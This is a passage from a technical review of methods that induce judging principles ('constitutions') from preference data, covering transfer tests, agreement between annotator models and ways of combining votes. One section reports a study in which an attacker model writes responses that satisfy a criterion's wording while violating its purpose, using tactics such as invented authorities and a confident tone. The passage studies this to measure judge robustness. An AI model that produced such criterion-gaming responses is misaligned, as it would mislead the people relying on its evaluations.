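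Rare exceptions are therefore better tested by collecting new pairs that meet their condition. If labellers stop preferring detail when the user asks for brevity, they should also do so for prompts on subjects absent from the original counterexamples. Clifford and colleagues report how whole constitutions perform and do not test individual exceptions, so nobody knows how many of their exceptions would hold on new pairs.

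### Other people

Findeis and colleagues also tested their personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users on each other's choices. They had picked users with different preferences, who had labelled nine and twelve pairs, and derived three principles for each user. Each constitution improved the LLM judge's agreement with the user it was derived from but did not transfer well to the other.

They repeated the test with two groups of PRISM participants, divided by region of birth. Earlier research had found that Group A ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than other participants did, and that Group B ranked Llama-2-7b lower. The constitutions were again most accurate for the group that supplied the data. Group A's constitutions favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detailed descriptions.

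Neither experiment had a held-out split, because there were too few pairs. Findeis and colleagues consider this acceptable when the aim is to explain a particular set of choices, but it makes the failure to transfer hard to interpret. The difference between a constitution's score on its own data and its score on another person's data has two components:

$$S_{\text{own, training}} - S_{\text{other}} = (S_{\text{own, training}} - S_{\text{own, held-out}}) + (S_{\text{own, held-out}} - S_{\text{other}})$$

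The first component measures overfitting, and the second measures how much worse the constitution fits the other person after accounting for overfitting. Without the held-out score, the experiment could not distinguish a constitution that captures a user's preferences from one that only memorised their twelve choices, because both would do well on that user and badly on the other.

The PRISM comparison may also confuse the groups' tastes with the styles of particular models. For Group A, the researchers used only the 30 pairs in which the participant chose Mistral-7b over another model, and for Group B only the 80 pairs in which the participant rejected Llama-2-7b. Group A's constitution could therefore reproduce every label by favouring Mistral-7b's style, and Group B's by penalising Llama-2-7b's. Two such constitutions would differ even if the groups had identical tastes. A useful control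 would be to derive a constitution from other participants who also chose Mistral-7b. If it also favoured concision, that principle would describe Mistral-7b better than it describes Group A.

A third experiment by Findeis and colleagues did keep its test pairs separate. They generated some constitutions from 100 pairs in which people chose the more helpful answer and others from 100 pairs in which people chose the less harmful answer, then tested them on 1,000 new pairs from each dataset. With each constitution, the judge did better on new pairs from the same dataset than it did without one. The harmlessness constitutions did not appear to transfer to the helpfulness data, nor the helpfulness constitutions to the harmlessness data.

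The failure to transfer is the right result here. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles against promoting illegal actions, and the prompts in that dataset try to draw out harmful answers. The safest response to such a prompt is often a refusal, which is also the least helpful response. A constitution that predicted the harmlessness and helpfulness choices equally well would probably have missed the difference between them.

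### Other datasets

Testing a principle on another dataset changes the prompts and responses as well as the people. Findeis and colleagues derived 400 candidate principles from 500 PRISM pairs and 500 Chatbot Arena pairs. They selected some that might reveal undesirable biases and tested them on more than 13,000 pairs, including pairs from AlpacaEval, which was not used to derive the candidates. Each cell below gives a principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

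| The principle favours a response that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The principle about vagueness had an accuracy well below 50% in all three datasets, including the one that the discoverer had not seen, so people usually chose the response it did not favor. The principle about neutrality reversed direction between Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It applied to more than 500 pairs in the first and more than 3,400 in the second, so chance is not a credible explanation.

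The reversal has at least two possible explanations. PRISM participants may value neutrality more than Chatbot Arena voters do. Or both groups may want neutral answers to controversial questions and informative answers to ordinary ones, in which case the principle lacks a condition. Testing the principle on only the controversial questions in Chatbot Arena would help decide between these explanations. If its accuracy there rose to about 58%, the missing condition would be the better explanation, and it would be the kind of condition ICAI+ looks for.

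Transfer tests are most informative when the tester first predicts the result. A principle about clear writing should hold for most users and datasets, but one that describes a single user's taste should fail for users with different tastes. If the single-user principle transfers everywhere, it is probably generic or has little effect on the judge's choices.

### An audit of six methods

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audited ICAI and five other methods that produce a reusable list of criteria for judging responses, all under the same conditions. Five of the six start from preference data: ICAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and the paper's own method, also called PReMISE. The sixth, AgentEval, starts from a description of the task and uses no preference labels.

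The audit used four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and the expert part of Chatbot Arena. From each dataset, every preference-based method received 1,000 pairs for discovery. The researchers used a separate 3,000 pairs to measure accuracy and another 500 for other checks. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B served as judges. With one prompt, the judge gave its verdict directly, and with the other, it first scored the responses on each criterion. Some tests with the second prompt used 1,000 pairs. Every verdict was the majority of five attempts.

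Three judges with two prompts each make six settings. The no-constitution baseline is unusable in one of them because DeepSeek-V3 often refused to fill in the scoring template when it had no criteria. The third column excludes that setting so that every method can be compared with the baseline. The last column gives the results of the attacks described below.

| Method | Accuracy, all six settings | Accuracy, five settings | Successful attacks |
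|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | – | 68.7% | – |
| ICAI | 67.5% | 67.8% | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 68.7% | 30% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 68.1% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 68.2% | 33% |
| PReMISE, first version | 65.0% | 65.1% | 46% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 68.6% | 68.5% | 43% |

ICAI scored 67.5%, about one point below the judges' score with no criteria in the five comparable settings. It beat this baseline in only one of the five, by 0.6 points. None of the other methods improved on the baseline average either. AgentEval used the same four criteria for every dataset (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance), yet it matched or beat most of the methods that learned from 1,000 labelled pairs.

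The missing gain does not prove the ICAI principles false, but a held-out accuracy of 67.5% is no evidence that they are true.

The first version of PReMISE scored well below the baseline. On UltraFeedback, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 82.0% to 73.4% when the judge gave its verdict directly. This version ranks criteria mainly by how often they distinguish the two responses in a pair, without checking which response people preferred. For instance, many pairs may differ in length, but people may prefer the longer response only half the time. The second version keeps only criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher, much as ICAI's testing step does, and it recovered the lost accuracy.

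Even the improved version did not help the small judge, Qwen3-32B. When it gave a direct verdict, it scored 66.4% with no criteria and 65.8% with PReMISE's. When it scored each criterion first, the figures were 68.7% and 67.0%. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a judge needs enough capacity to use such lists. The length of PReMISE's list, about 20 criteria, may be part of the problem, although ICAI supplied only two to four and also fell below the baseline when Qwen3-32B had to score each one.

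### Where the criteria apply

For the lists derived from UltraFeedback, Roy and colleagues also measured how often the criteria were relevant to a prompt. They gave a model each criterion with a prompt and used it to classify whether a response could succeed or fail on that criterion. Relevance differs from coverage, which also depends on the two responses.

The ICAI criteria were relevant to 63.0% of UltraFeedback prompts and 67.6% of prompts from another dataset. Roy and colleagues regard criteria that apply more often outside their own domain as too generic to show what is distinctive about it. The four principles support this view, since two of them favor a more detailed explanation and clear context. The criticism is fair if someone presents the list as a description of UltraFeedback in particular, but it does not make the principles wrong, because a general preference for detail should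 apply everywhere. The comparison also covers only one ICAI constitution and measures only relevance, so the principles may still predict choices less well on the second dataset.

Auto-Rubric has the opposite problem. Its criteria for UltraFeedback include correct use of a particular cipher and the size of turkey that fits in an oven. On average, fewer than one of its 20 criteria was relevant to an UltraFeedback prompt, yet Auto-Rubric had the highest mean accuracy of the six methods across the four datasets. The instructions let the judge decide which criteria matter, so it could ignore the irrelevant ones and follow its own preferences. The same weakness hid the narrow principles in the DeepSeek run.

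Roy and colleagues ran another test that leaves the judge less freedom. A model scored both responses on each criterion, and a logistic regression predicted the label from those scores alone. ICAI's accuracy fell to 61.4%, the lowest of the six methods, perhaps partly because its constitutions contained so little. The one for HH-RLHF had three principles, about abrupt punctuation, empathy and a confident tone, and none mentions harm. Findeis and colleagues had obtained principles against illegal actions from only 100 pairs, but all of them came from the harmlessness data. A short list drawn from mixed data can miss a consideration that decides the preferences in one part of the data.

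### Responses that exploit the wording

Ordinary test pairs rarely include a response that satisfies the wording of a principle but is bad in every other way. Such responses are informative because they separate the quality a principle names from the qualities that usually accompany it. They also become more common if developers train a model to satisfy the principles.

Roy and colleagues produced them with three models in different roles.

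1. The attacker, Kimi K2 Thinking, reads one criterion, a user's prompt and a good reference answer. It writes a response intended to score highly on the criterion while violating its purpose. It has six strategies, which include impressive formatting, invented authorities and needless complexity.
2. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores the response on that criterion. A score of at least 7 out of 10 counts as high.
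3. The verifier, Mistral Large 3, examines the high-scoring responses and decides whether each one earned its score or exploited the criterion. It does not know which strategy the attacker used.

An attack succeeds if the response gets a high score and the verifier labels it as an exploit. With 500 attempts per criterion, 52% of attacks on ICAI criteria succeeded, the highest rate of any method. The rate ranged from 43% on the expert Chatbot Arena data to 69% on HH-RLHF, where a confident tone or tidy punctuation is nearly enough to satisfy one of the principles.

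The exact percentages depend on the verifier. Roy and colleagues compared its decisions with the majority view of three people on 42 responses. The verifier labelled 22 as exploits, and the people agreed on 16 of them. It also missed three exploits that the people identified. So the true success rate for ICAI could be noticeably lower than 52%, although a sample of 42 is too small for a precise correction.

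A low success rate for the attacker doesn't necessarily mean the criteria are good either. Auto-Rubric had the lowest rate, at 30%, which Roy and colleagues attribute partly to criteria so narrow that the attacker could seldom find a suitable prompt. Specific criteria that apply widely give the attacker a clearer target.

If developers want to use an induced constitution as a standard of quality, an attack that succeeds half the time reveals a serious defect. If they only want it to describe past choices, the same result is ambiguous, because voters who really were swayed by a confident tone might also have chosen a confident but empty answer.

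Showing the exploiting responses to the original labellers, or to similar people, next to ordinary good answers would test whether the principle describes the real reason for their preferences. If people choose the exploits, the principle describes a real weakness in their judgement, but if they reject exploits that the principle favours, it describes something that only accompanied the real reason. Roy and colleagues asked people only whether responses were exploits, so their results do not settle this.

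Rewording criteria can make them harder to exploit. The revisions added clauses on what the judge should not reward, limits on the score when a response has a fatal flaw, and conditions on when a criterion applies. These changes reduced the success rate of attacks on the first version of PReMISE from 46% to 36%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly moved, from 65.0% to 64.9%. However, the new clauses partly address what the attacker invented, which no labeller saw. The reworded criteria may be better instructions for the judge, but they no longer explain why people chose as they did.

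## Changing the model that reads the principles

In this check, several annotator models apply the same principles to the same pairs, whereas tests on new data change the pairs and usually keep the annotator model. If a principle's wording determines which response it favours, competent models should vote the same way.

### Two kinds of disagreement

The procedure has four steps.

1. The tester fixes the principles, the pairs, the prompt, and the order in which the two responses appear.
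2. Several annotator models vote on every combination of principle and pair.
3. Each model votes again on the same cases, to measure how often it disagrees with itself.
4. The tester compares the votes of different models, and then the repeated votes of each model.

Two models can disagree about whether a principle applies or about which response it favours. One principle derived from PRISM favours "more detailed cleaning steps", and models might disagree about whether it applies to a recipe that ends with washing the pan. Another, from AlpacaEval, favours "more specific and professional language". It applies to almost any pair, but if one answer is more specific and the other more professional, the wording doesn't determine which one to vote for.

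Clifford and colleagues measure coverage agreement and vote agreement separately. Coverage agreement is the share of cases on which two sets of votes match about whether the principle applies. Vote agreement is the share with the same preferred response, among cases where the principle applies according to both sets. They took ten ordinary ICAI principles and ten refined ones from each of their six models, and had all six models vote on test pairs from the three datasets.

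| | ICAI, different models | ICAI, same model rerun | ICAI+, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage agreement | 82.8% | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Vote agreement | 72.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% as the vote agreement for unrefined principles, but its detailed tables show that this figure belongs to the refined ones.)

Chance could produce most of the coverage agreement, even though it looks like the better result. ICAI principles apply to few pairs, and two models that usually answer "not applicable" will usually agree. If both models mark a principle as applicable at random on a share *c* of pairs, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². With the means and spreads of coverage that Clifford and colleagues report for their ICAI constitutions, this averages about 83%, no lower than the agreement they observed. Refined principles have a mean coverage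 of about 50%, compared with 17% for ICAI principles, and their chance level is only about 73%. Agreement beyond chance therefore probably rose with refinement, although raw agreement fell slightly. The comparison is rough, because the principles sampled for the agreement test may have had different coverage from those in the constitutions.

Vote agreement would be 50% by chance, so 72.2% is a little under halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. The prompt may be part of the reason agreement isn't higher. It tells the annotator model to be decisive, to answer "None" only if a rule truly cannot apply, and otherwise to pick whichever response "fits better overall". As a result, some doubts about whether a principle applies turn into nearly random votes. A prompt that made it easier to abstain might raise vote agreement without changing the principles.

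### How much of the disagreement is noise

A simple calculation separates random variation from real differences between annotator models. Suppose each model has a usual choice in every case, the response it would pick most often over many votes, and any single vote departs from that choice with the same small probability. Two runs of one model agree 80.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, that implies about 11% of votes depart from the model's usual choice.

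Two different models with the same settled reading would also agree 80.5% of the time. If their settled readings are opposite, they agree only when exactly one of them departs from its reading, which happens 19.5% of the time. Let *d* be the share of cases with opposite settled readings. Then:

$$0.805(1-d)+0.195d=0.722 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{0.805-0.722}{0.61}\approx 0.14$$

Under this model, two annotator models settle on different readings in about 14% of votes (*d*). Noise alone would make them disagree on 19.5% of votes, which is 70% of the 27.8% disagreement observed. *d* could be as low as 6% or as high as 20% at the far ends of the two confidence intervals.

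The calculation assumes that there are two options, that all models are equally noisy, and that noise is independent between models and equally likely on every case. The last assumption is the least plausible, since some cases are surely harder than others. If all the noise instead fell on hard cases, where every model picks either option with equal probability, about 39% of cases would have to be hard to give 80.5% agreement between reruns. The models would then hold opposite stable readings on about 8% of all cases. Unequal noise between models also inflates *d* a little, because a steady model and an erratic one agree less often than the average of their rerun agreement rates.

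The 19.5% rerun noise is oddly high compared with other results at temperature zero, the setting Clifford and colleagues used for every call. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.) *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% at temperature one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the rate of changed verdicts at temperature zero was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests.

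The task may be harder. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that self-agreement depends heavily on what a judge has to assess. On one benchmark, the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Alternatively, something else may have changed between the reruns, such as the order of the responses, but Clifford and colleagues don't say whether it did. This matters for the calculation because the reruns measure the right noise only if they vary the same things as the comparison between models.

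More reruns would make the model largely unnecessary. If 11% of votes differ from the settled reading, the majority of five votes differs from it only about 1% of the time, so a tester could compare settled readings almost directly. Cases that stay split over five runs would show where the votes are random.

Repetition can't correct a reading that is consistently wrong, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that score essays. Temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between reruns, but each judge's severity barely changed with it. Averaging more runs therefore makes the score more precise without removing the judge's bias.

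### Giving a whole constitution to another model

Findeis and colleagues tested how well constitutions written by one model work when another model applies them. GPT-4o wrote constitutions for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, and other models then used them to judge the test pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same constitutions as GPT-4o. The two Claude models used only the constitution that had done best on the training pairs, and the researchers ran GPT-4o again with that one for comparison.

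| Judge | Constitutions | No constitution | With constitution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Six | 26.9% | 66.4% | 39.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Six | 35.9% | 39.5% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | Best one | 26.2% | 70.0% | 43.8 |
| Claude-3-Opus | Best one | 24.2% | 58.9% | 34.6 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Best one | 36.9% | 59.7% | 22.7 |

The Claude models scored about 11 points below GPT-4o, and Findeis and colleagues conclude that the constitution transfers well to them, with some loss. Although the two Claude models had similar final scores, Claude-3-Opus kept about four fifths of GPT-4o's gain and Claude-3-Haiku about half. These results come from one constitution and 65 test pairs, so a gap of 11 points is about seven pairs.

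GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores barely changed. In the larger run, with 324 test pairs, it improved somewhat more, from 45.8% to 54.2%, but that is still close to guessing. The model can follow principles that oppose its own preferences, since a constitution raised it from 0% to 84% on the small synthetic dataset with reversed labels. But the synthetic pairs differ in obvious ways, such as a rude reply against a polite one. On AlpacaEval, the model had to pick responses with traits like "incorrect or nonsensical logic", and a weak model may not be able to tell which response has them. A failure to transfer can therefore come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than a fault in the principles.

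The original labels would not have revealed the problem, because both models already shared most of those preferences. On those labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.4% with a constitution, almost the same as GPT-4o.

An LLM judge also has to weigh the principles against one another, so two judges can interpret each principle the same way and still reach different verdicts. Clifford and colleagues' test isolates interpretation by using votes on single principles.

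### Weak models or ambiguous text

When models disagree about a principle, a weak model may be misreading clear text, or the text may be ambiguous. A better annotator model can fix a misreading, but an ambiguous principle is an incomplete explanation whichever model applies it.

Clifford and colleagues' results by model give some support to the first reading. GPT-5.4-nano, which they call the weakest of the six, averaged 66% vote agreement with the other five on ICAI principles. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o averaged 79% with one another, almost as high as the 80.5% average when one model was rerun. If every model had that same rerun agreement, *d* would be about 3% among those three and 23% for comparisons involving GPT-5.4-nano.

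I would not put much weight on the 3%, because stronger models may also repeat their own votes more often, and Clifford and colleagues report rerun agreement only as an average. If those three models repeat their own votes 90% of the time, the same 79% agreement implies that their settled readings differ in 14% of votes. Determining whether capable models share a reading of these principles would require their individual rerun agreement rates, which nobody has published.

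Comparing rules while keeping the models the same gives stronger evidence for ambiguity. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge, one rule at a time, whether real chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

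One dissenter among five models is enough to count as disagreement, which is a low bar. With the 11% noise rate estimated above, five models that read a rule identically would still disagree 44% of the time, so a rule with 50% disagreement may only be noisy. That noise rate can't produce 85% disagreement, however, and a general weakness in the models wouldn't explain why they agree so much more on other rules. He and colleagues also took the five rules with the most disagreement and told every model how to interpret them, for instance narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no such instruction, so the wording had evidently left them a choice of interpretation.

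Models can disagree about how to apply principles even when the text is long and carefully written. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three frontier models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole of OpenAI's model spec, the company's detailed public document on how its models should behave. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the spec. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

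In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-assessment algorithm and received a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the response compliant because it disclosed nothing proprietary. o3 judged that it violated the section on regulated advice because it lacked a disclaimer that it did not come from a licensed professional. The models differed over whether a teaching example counts as financial advice, and neither had overlooked anything. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they examined were of this kind.

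Two features of the study lower agreement. The scenarios are designed to force a trade-off between two values, so they are harder than ordinary requests. The judges also differed in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 only 35.5%, so they must have disagreed on at least 12.6% of them. An annotator model that compares two responses does not need a threshold for compliance, so the disagreement due to strictness may not carry over to induced constitutions.

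Even the same model can apply a rule differently depending on whether other rules accompany it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared how six judges applied a rule by itself and within a list of 57 rules simplified from the model spec. The comparison used 500 scenarios and repeated every call five times. Putting a rule in the list significantly changed the verdicts for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, nearly always towards leniency.

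This affects the procedure because ICAI and the prompt from Clifford and colleagues both present several principles at once. If the tester changes which principles share a prompt, the votes may change. Findeis and colleagues expected such effects to be weaker when a model compares two responses, though nobody seems to have checked this. Their expectation seems reasonable, since leniency towards both responses would not change which one is better.

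Liao and colleagues also tried both remedies. They measured how often a judge's verdict on the whole list contradicted its verdicts on the separate rules. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to be consistent cut this from 70.9% of scenarios to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules while keeping the judge fixed also helped. The two best rewrites made 18% and 21% of scenarios consistent and made 4% newly inconsistent. They conclude that flawed reasoning and poor drafting both contribute to the contradictions, and I think the same is probably true of induced principles.

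The pattern of votes can help to tell the causes apart for a particular principle.

| Pattern over repeated runs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A model keeps changing its own vote | Noise, or a case where the principle barely applies |
| One weaker model steadily opposes several stronger ones that agree | That model misreads the principle |
| Strong models are each steady but split among themselves | The wording supports two readings |

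In the last case, the tester can write out both readings as separate principles and see which better predicts held-out labels. "Specific and professional language" would become one principle about specificity and another about professional tone. If only one predicts the labels, the original wording obscured the more informative principle.

### When all the models agree

Models can agree closely and still miss the meaning the labellers had in mind. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one without the debate through which people normally work out its meaning. They think He and colleagues are wrong to treat disagreement between models as a fault to remove. They argue that when models differ over what benefits humanity, the rule leaves open a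 moral question on which reasonable people disagree. If every model had given the same answer, they would still have been choosing an interpretation, but the choice would have been harder to see.

The objection is strongest for a constitution that governs a model's behaviour, where someone has to decide what "harmful" will mean. An induced constitution describes choices people have already made, so one reading often fits them better, and the test with two separate principles can help find it. The objection still applies when labellers understood a word differently from one another. Some may have thought a response respectful because it was formal, others because it didn't lecture them. A principle that favours "the more respectful response" would then cover two different reasons, and annotator models that all equate respect with formality would agree with one another while misdescribing the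 labellers who cared about not being lectured.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that models share interpretations of criteria that people don't. They gave identical criteria to three LLM judges and two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On each of the seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

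The judges also made the same mistakes as one another. Where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The noise calculation counts a shared misreading as agreement, so it can't detect these errors. It estimates only how much the models differ from one another, and they could differ much more from the labellers.

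### What to report

A constitution's agreement figures are hard to use without the conditions that produced them. The report should give the exact version of every model and the dates of the runs, since providers can change the model behind a name. Rao and Callison-Burch date each of their runs. For their whole-rubric tests, they also sent a random 10% of the items again to measure variation between runs, which gives a baseline with few extra calls. The report should also include the full prompt, including the instruction on when to abstain, the temperature, the number of principles per call, and whatever changed between reruns.

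Each model needs its own rerun figure. An average can't show whether the models answer consistently but interpret a principle differently, or interpret it the same way but answer inconsistently, as the three stronger models in Clifford and colleagues' test show.

The tester should also break down results by principle, because an average of 72% could come from thirty mildly unclear principles, or from twenty clear ones and ten on which the models vote at random. This takes more data than a typical test set contains. A principle with 15% coverage applies to about 19 of 128 test pairs, which leaves a margin of error of 20 points on its vote agreement. With 400 pairs the margin is still about 11 points. For narrow principles, the tester will have to collect more pairs to which they apply. These pairs don't need human labels, since the check only compares models with one another.

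## Checking how the principles are combined

A flat list of principles doesn't include a rule for turning votes into a verdict, and a constitution would need one even if every annotator model cast the same votes. To find out how much the rule matters, a tester keeps the principles and the pairs fixed and changes only the executor.

In the ten-pair example used earlier, P1 favours the more detailed response, P2 the more polite one, and P3 the one that admits uncertainty. An executor could follow P1 wherever it applies, and otherwise try P2, then P3. It could equally well start with P2, or count votes. In the table, a plus marks a verdict that matches the label.

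| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, then P2, then P3 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 7 |
| P2, then P3, then P1 | + | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | 8 |
| Majority vote | + | + | + | + | − | + | + | tie | − | + | 7 |

The two orders have similar scores, but they give the same verdict on only seven of the ten pairs. The majority vote gets seven right and two wrong, and it ties on pair 8, with P1 on one side and P3 on the other. The wording of the principles gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over the others.

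A rule that uses only these votes and treats the two responses alike can get at most eight pairs right. P1 opposes both P2 and P3 on pairs 5 and 7, but it is right on pair 5 and wrong on pair 7, so any such rule must fail on one of them. P1 votes alone on pairs 2, 3, 4 and 9, and is wrong only on pair 9, so a rule that got pair 9 right would get the other three wrong. To do better, an executor would need information beyond the votes, such as what the user had asked for.

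*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three cases: consensus, where the principles favour the same response; conflict, where they favour different ones; and indifference, where none clearly favours either. In its example of a conflict, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, but "See a doctor" better fits a principle about referring people to experts. In conflict and indifference, whoever applies the principles has to use discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises that work as finding that a large portion of alignment data falls into these two cases. Rewriting the list may not help much, because adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided.

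Long documents written by people have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and collected answers from twelve models. On more than 220,000 of them, at least two models differed significantly in the value they favoured. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against the company's model spec. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Zhang and colleagues also found direct contradictions among the principles.

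### Five executors on the same principles

Clifford and colleagues compared five executors. Besides the LLM judge and the majority vote, in which ties go to response A, they tested three others:

- The priority vote follows whichever applicable principle has the highest accuracy.
- The decision tree is a flowchart learned from the training pairs. Each step checks one principle's vote, and each end point, or leaf, names a winner.
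- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Every method except the judge uses only the annotator model's votes, so a reader can in principle trace how each one produces its verdict. The table gives averages over the same 18 combinations of model and dataset as before. ICAI+ is the version that filters and rewrites the principles.

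| Executor | ICAI: test accuracy | ICAI: agreement with judge | ICAI+: test accuracy | ICAI+: agreement with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

Two executors with nearly equal accuracy can apply quite different decision rules. With refined principles, the judge is less than one point more accurate than the majority vote, but the two give opposite verdicts on 21.6% of pairs. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, the judge alone is right on about 11% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on about 10%. With ordinary principles, they disagree on 26.6% of pairs; the judge alone is right on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%.

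This helps to explain why *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither weights nor a hierarchy of criteria improved accuracy consistently when the criteria and the judgments on each criterion were kept fixed. With one judge, weights added just 0.27 points. Similarly, the majority and priority votes in Clifford and colleagues' test differ by only 0.6 points with ordinary principles, yet they disagree on 16.6% of pairs. Even if the combination rule hardly affects the score, it matters for explaining why one response won.

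Some of the disagreement may be noise. Clifford and colleagues report how often a model repeats its votes on single principles, but not how often the judge repeats its verdict on a whole constitution. High agreement can also be misleading. Thirty near-copies of one principle would produce almost the same verdict under any executor, because there would be no competing principles to weigh.

### Where the judge's lead comes from

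Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge's accuracy comes partly from its unstated policy for ignoring principles, adding missing criteria and settling conflicts. If the judge were filling gaps in the list of principles, better principles should reduce its lead, and refining them cut it from 3.8 points to 0.9.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) also finds that a judge's verdict can depart from its own assessments. It uses a measure called schematic adherence, in which a judge scores a response on each criterion and gives an overall verdict, and a regression predicts the verdict from the scores. The regression explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Random variation in the verdicts would also lower these figures, so a hidden policy does not account for all of the unexplained variation.

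The size of the judge's lead is weaker evidence, because several features of the experiment could also have produced it. One is the greedy selection of principles, which overfits the majority vote to the training pairs. The judge's lead on test pairs was 3.0 points with greedy selection and 1.4 points with ICAI's simpler ranking.

Ties also make the majority vote less accurate. The researchers balanced the order of the responses, so giving every tie to response A is equivalent to guessing at random. If 26% of pairs had tied votes or no votes, the majority vote would have been as accurate on the remaining pairs as the judge was overall. Clifford and colleagues don't report the actual share. In the DeepSeek run on AlpacaEval, 30 principles produced an average of only two votes per pair, so ties and empty votes were probably common.

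The judge also had more information, because its template includes the user's prompt, while the annotator model's template contains only the two responses and the principles. The judge can therefore detect when a fluent response answers the wrong question. The missing prompt matters even more for refined principles with conditions such as "except when the prompt requests brevity", because the annotator model has to infer the request from the responses.

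The remaining gap after refinement comes entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, with which the judge averaged 62.7% and the majority vote 57.4%. For the other five models, the two averages are within a tenth of a point of each other. GPT-5.4-nano's judgments on single principles also agreed least with those of other models, so poor votes are a plausible cause of the gap.

Assessing a response as a whole may sometimes be easier than assessing it in parts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four LLM judges decide how well reference material supported an answer. On one dataset, the judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they assessed the answer as a whole than when they split it into pieces, but on another, splitting was at least as accurate. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), splitting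 a rubric into separate criteria cut GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.54 to 0.17 on one task, which the paper attributes partly to how the scores were aggregated.

A tester could separate these explanations by giving a language model only the principles and the votes, without the responses. Any lead it still had over the majority vote would come from combining the votes better. The rest of the judge's lead would come from reading the prompt and responses, and the no-constitution baseline would show how well the judge did without the principles.

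### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

The decision tree was the least accurate executor with both sets of principles. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason: a tree is a very inefficient way to count votes. They prove that a tree that computes the majority of *d* votes exactly, where *d* is odd, needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves. The proof has three steps.

1. Consider a leaf that names response A. The path to it must have found at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A. Otherwise all the unread votes could be for B, and the leaf would be wrong.
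2. At most (*d* − 1)/2 votes remain unread, so the leaf covers at most 2^((*d*−1)/2) of the possible vote patterns.
3. Response A has the majority in half of all patterns, which is 2^(*d*−1). Dividing this by the most that one leaf can cover gives the bound.

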